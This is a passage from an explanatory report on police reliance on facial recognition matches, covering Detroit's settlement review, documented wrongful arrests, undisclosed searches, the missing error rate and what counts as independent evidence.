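Detroit also agreed to review its past cases. The department's civil rights division had 180 days, until about the end of 2024, to find every arrest or warrant between February 2017 and August 2023 that had followed a facial recognition lead. For each one, it had to find out whether police had held a line-up and what independent evidence they had. If they had no independent evidence, the department had to tell the prosecutor. The agreement does not require the department to publish the results or to tell the person it arrested.

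The review was possible because the unit that runs the searches had logged requests since 2017. The new rules require the police to keep an audit trail of searches for only one year, so a department that deleted its records after that could not repeat the review.

The federal court can enforce the agreement until June 2028, and the city may not weaken the new protections before then. The police must also send a civilian board a weekly report of how many searches they ran and how many produced leads, but the report doesn't have to include how many leads were wrong.

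### Arrests without other evidence

Many departments already had a rule that a match was only a lead. In January 2025, *The Washington Post* published an investigation of whether they followed it. Reporters identified 75 departments that used facial recognition and got records of arrests that followed matches from 40 of them, according to *AI Facial Recognition Software Is Fueling A Rise In False Arrests*. The records from 23 of these departments were detailed enough to show what other evidence officers had.

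Fifteen of the 23 police departments with detailed records, in 12 states, had arrested people without any evidence other than a facial recognition match, according to Fortune (2025). This doesn't show what share of arrests lacked other evidence, and departments with detailed records may not be typical. Techdirt's *Cops Are Still Bypassing Facial Recognition Controls To Build Cases* reports that in some cases an officer had simply decided that the two faces matched, or had shown a witness the suspect's photograph.

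One of the departments was in Florence, Kentucky, where police had relied on uncorroborated matches in at least four cases, with mixed outcomes. The local prosecutor defended the officers' judgment. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio over a fraudulent cheque in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 a federal judge let his lawsuit against a Florence detective go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge has not yet decided whether the detective is liable.

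Newser's *A Growing Problem* (2025) reports that the *Post* found eight wrongful arrests and said these were probably "a small sample of the problem". CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that more than a dozen cases were known by June 2026.

US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old from Tennessee, at gunpoint in July 2025 while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, had identified her as a suspect. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that she spent six months in jail and that her lawsuit alleges the police treated the facial recognition match as probable cause without corroborating it. No court has yet tested that claim. One obvious check would have been whether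 she had travelled to North Dakota.

British inspectors found some of the same habits in November 2026. Some investigators did not know that the results were "intelligence rather than evidence", and some made too few other inquiries before acting on a possible match. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report.

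### Searches that defendants never heard about

A defendant who doesn't know about a facial recognition search can't challenge it. The *Post* had earlier obtained records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations, across 15 states, in which police used the technology. beSpacific's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* reports that the authorities routinely failed to tell the defendants. Some officers worded their reports to obscure the software's role, according to Biometric Update.

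Such a report might say only that a witness identified the suspect. The defence would have no reason to ask how he was chosen for the line-up, how poor the probe image was, or who else the software had suggested. A jury would hear that a witness picked one man out of six, but not that software had already selected him from a database by his face. Most defendants never reach a jury. Phil Mayor, one of Williams's lawyers, says that people charged after a match and a line-up often face "significant pressure to plead guilty".

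The Detroit settlement only requires the police to give the forms to the prosecutor. The ACLU's summary says that the defence "may" then be able to get them. Michigan Public, however, reported that the settlement requires police and prosecutors to inform defence lawyers.

New York's records also have gaps. The city's Department of Investigation reported on 17 November 2026 that the police largely comply with the surveillance disclosure law but are weak in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*. Supervisors did not review about a third of the roughly 26,000 searches that the police Intelligence Division ran in 2025, CaraComp reports. Legal Aid alleges that one unit in the division avoids the required paperwork and asks other agencies, including the fire department, to run searches for it, according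 to Particle News.

Blake (2026) reports in *Despite police department ban, facial recognition technology lingers* that Milwaukee's police have stopped using facial recognition software, but that cases in which they used it are still in the courts.

### The police case, and the missing error rate

Police have good reasons to want facial recognition. It can give them a name when they have only a picture, and a careful investigation can then show whether the name is right. One man in England admitted 79 burglaries after police identified him this way. New York's police say the technology has helped them close several high-profile violent cases and is never the sole cause for an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD’s use of facial recognition*. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reports that British inspectors urged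 forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" it by searching available databases before closing an investigation. Witnesses also identify the wrong person in cases that involve no software.

Known errors are few compared with the number of searches. British police ran more than 250,000 searches in 2024. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, said there was no evidence that bias in the software behind the national police database had harmed anyone, though it attributed this to luck rather than design. In New York, Legal Aid knows of seven wrongful arrests in five years.

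Wrongful arrests are best compared with the number of arrests that followed a match, which few departments publish. Dividing errors by searches would mean very little, because most searches produce no positive match. A review by the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 positive matches in 4,006 searches. One false match among those 81 would be 0.02% of the searches but 1.2% of the matches.

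Nobody knows how many wrongful arrests have followed facial recognition matches. Such an arrest usually becomes known because the person could prove he was elsewhere, learned about the search and had a lawyer willing to pursue it. An innocent person who pleaded guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail appears in the records as a success. Dropped charges don't prove that the wrong person was arrested, because prosecutors sometimes drop charges against guilty people. An arrest made without independent evidence may also be of the right person.

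Some police departments may not have wanted to know how often facial recognition software was wrong. New York's police stopped tracking the software's accuracy in 2015 after finding too many errors, according to documents described in *NYPD documents reveal 'surveillance abuses'*, a report by the small news site CounterVortex.

A review like Detroit's can help measure whether officers follow the rule by counting arrests made without independent support. To measure false leads directly, a department could give its analysts pictures of volunteers who are not in the database and count how often the analysts return a name.

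### Evidence that does not depend on a face

Maryland law allows a facial recognition match to support an arrest only with "additional, independently obtained evidence". The ACLU of Maryland has asked the state police to make clear that a line-up held after a search doesn't count. Evidence is a useful check on a match if it would probably rule out an innocent lookalike.

| Evidence | Would it expose an innocent lookalike? |
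|---|---|
| Second examiner or detective compares the photographs | Rarely; they judge the same resemblance |
| Witness picks the suspect from a line-up after the match | Rarely, for the same reason |
| Suspect has an arrest record | No, if the database contains only arrest and parole photographs |
| Height noted before the search | Often, if the difference is large |
| Phone location data | Usually, if he was carrying the phone |
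| Alibi from work records, receipts or other people | Usually, though friends and relatives may lie |
| Fingerprints or DNA from the crime | Usually, if the culprit must have left them |

The case of Trevis Williams shows how easy some of these checks are. New York police arrested him in April 2025 after a facial recognition match in a public lewdness case. He said the man they wanted was 5 feet 6 inches tall, while he is 6 feet 2. Phone data indicated that he had been elsewhere. He spent two days in jail, and the case ended in July.

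His lawyer says that prosecutors continued the case even after she told them about evidence that he was nowhere near the scene. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks after a match even though DNA and fingerprints pointed to another possible suspect, and the *Post* found no sign that anyone had charged that man. Independent evidence can prevent a wrongful arrest only if the police are willing to drop a suspect because of it. Detroit's form has boxes for evidence that supports an arrest but none for evidence against it. American auditors, by contrast, must keep evidence against their conclusions in their files.
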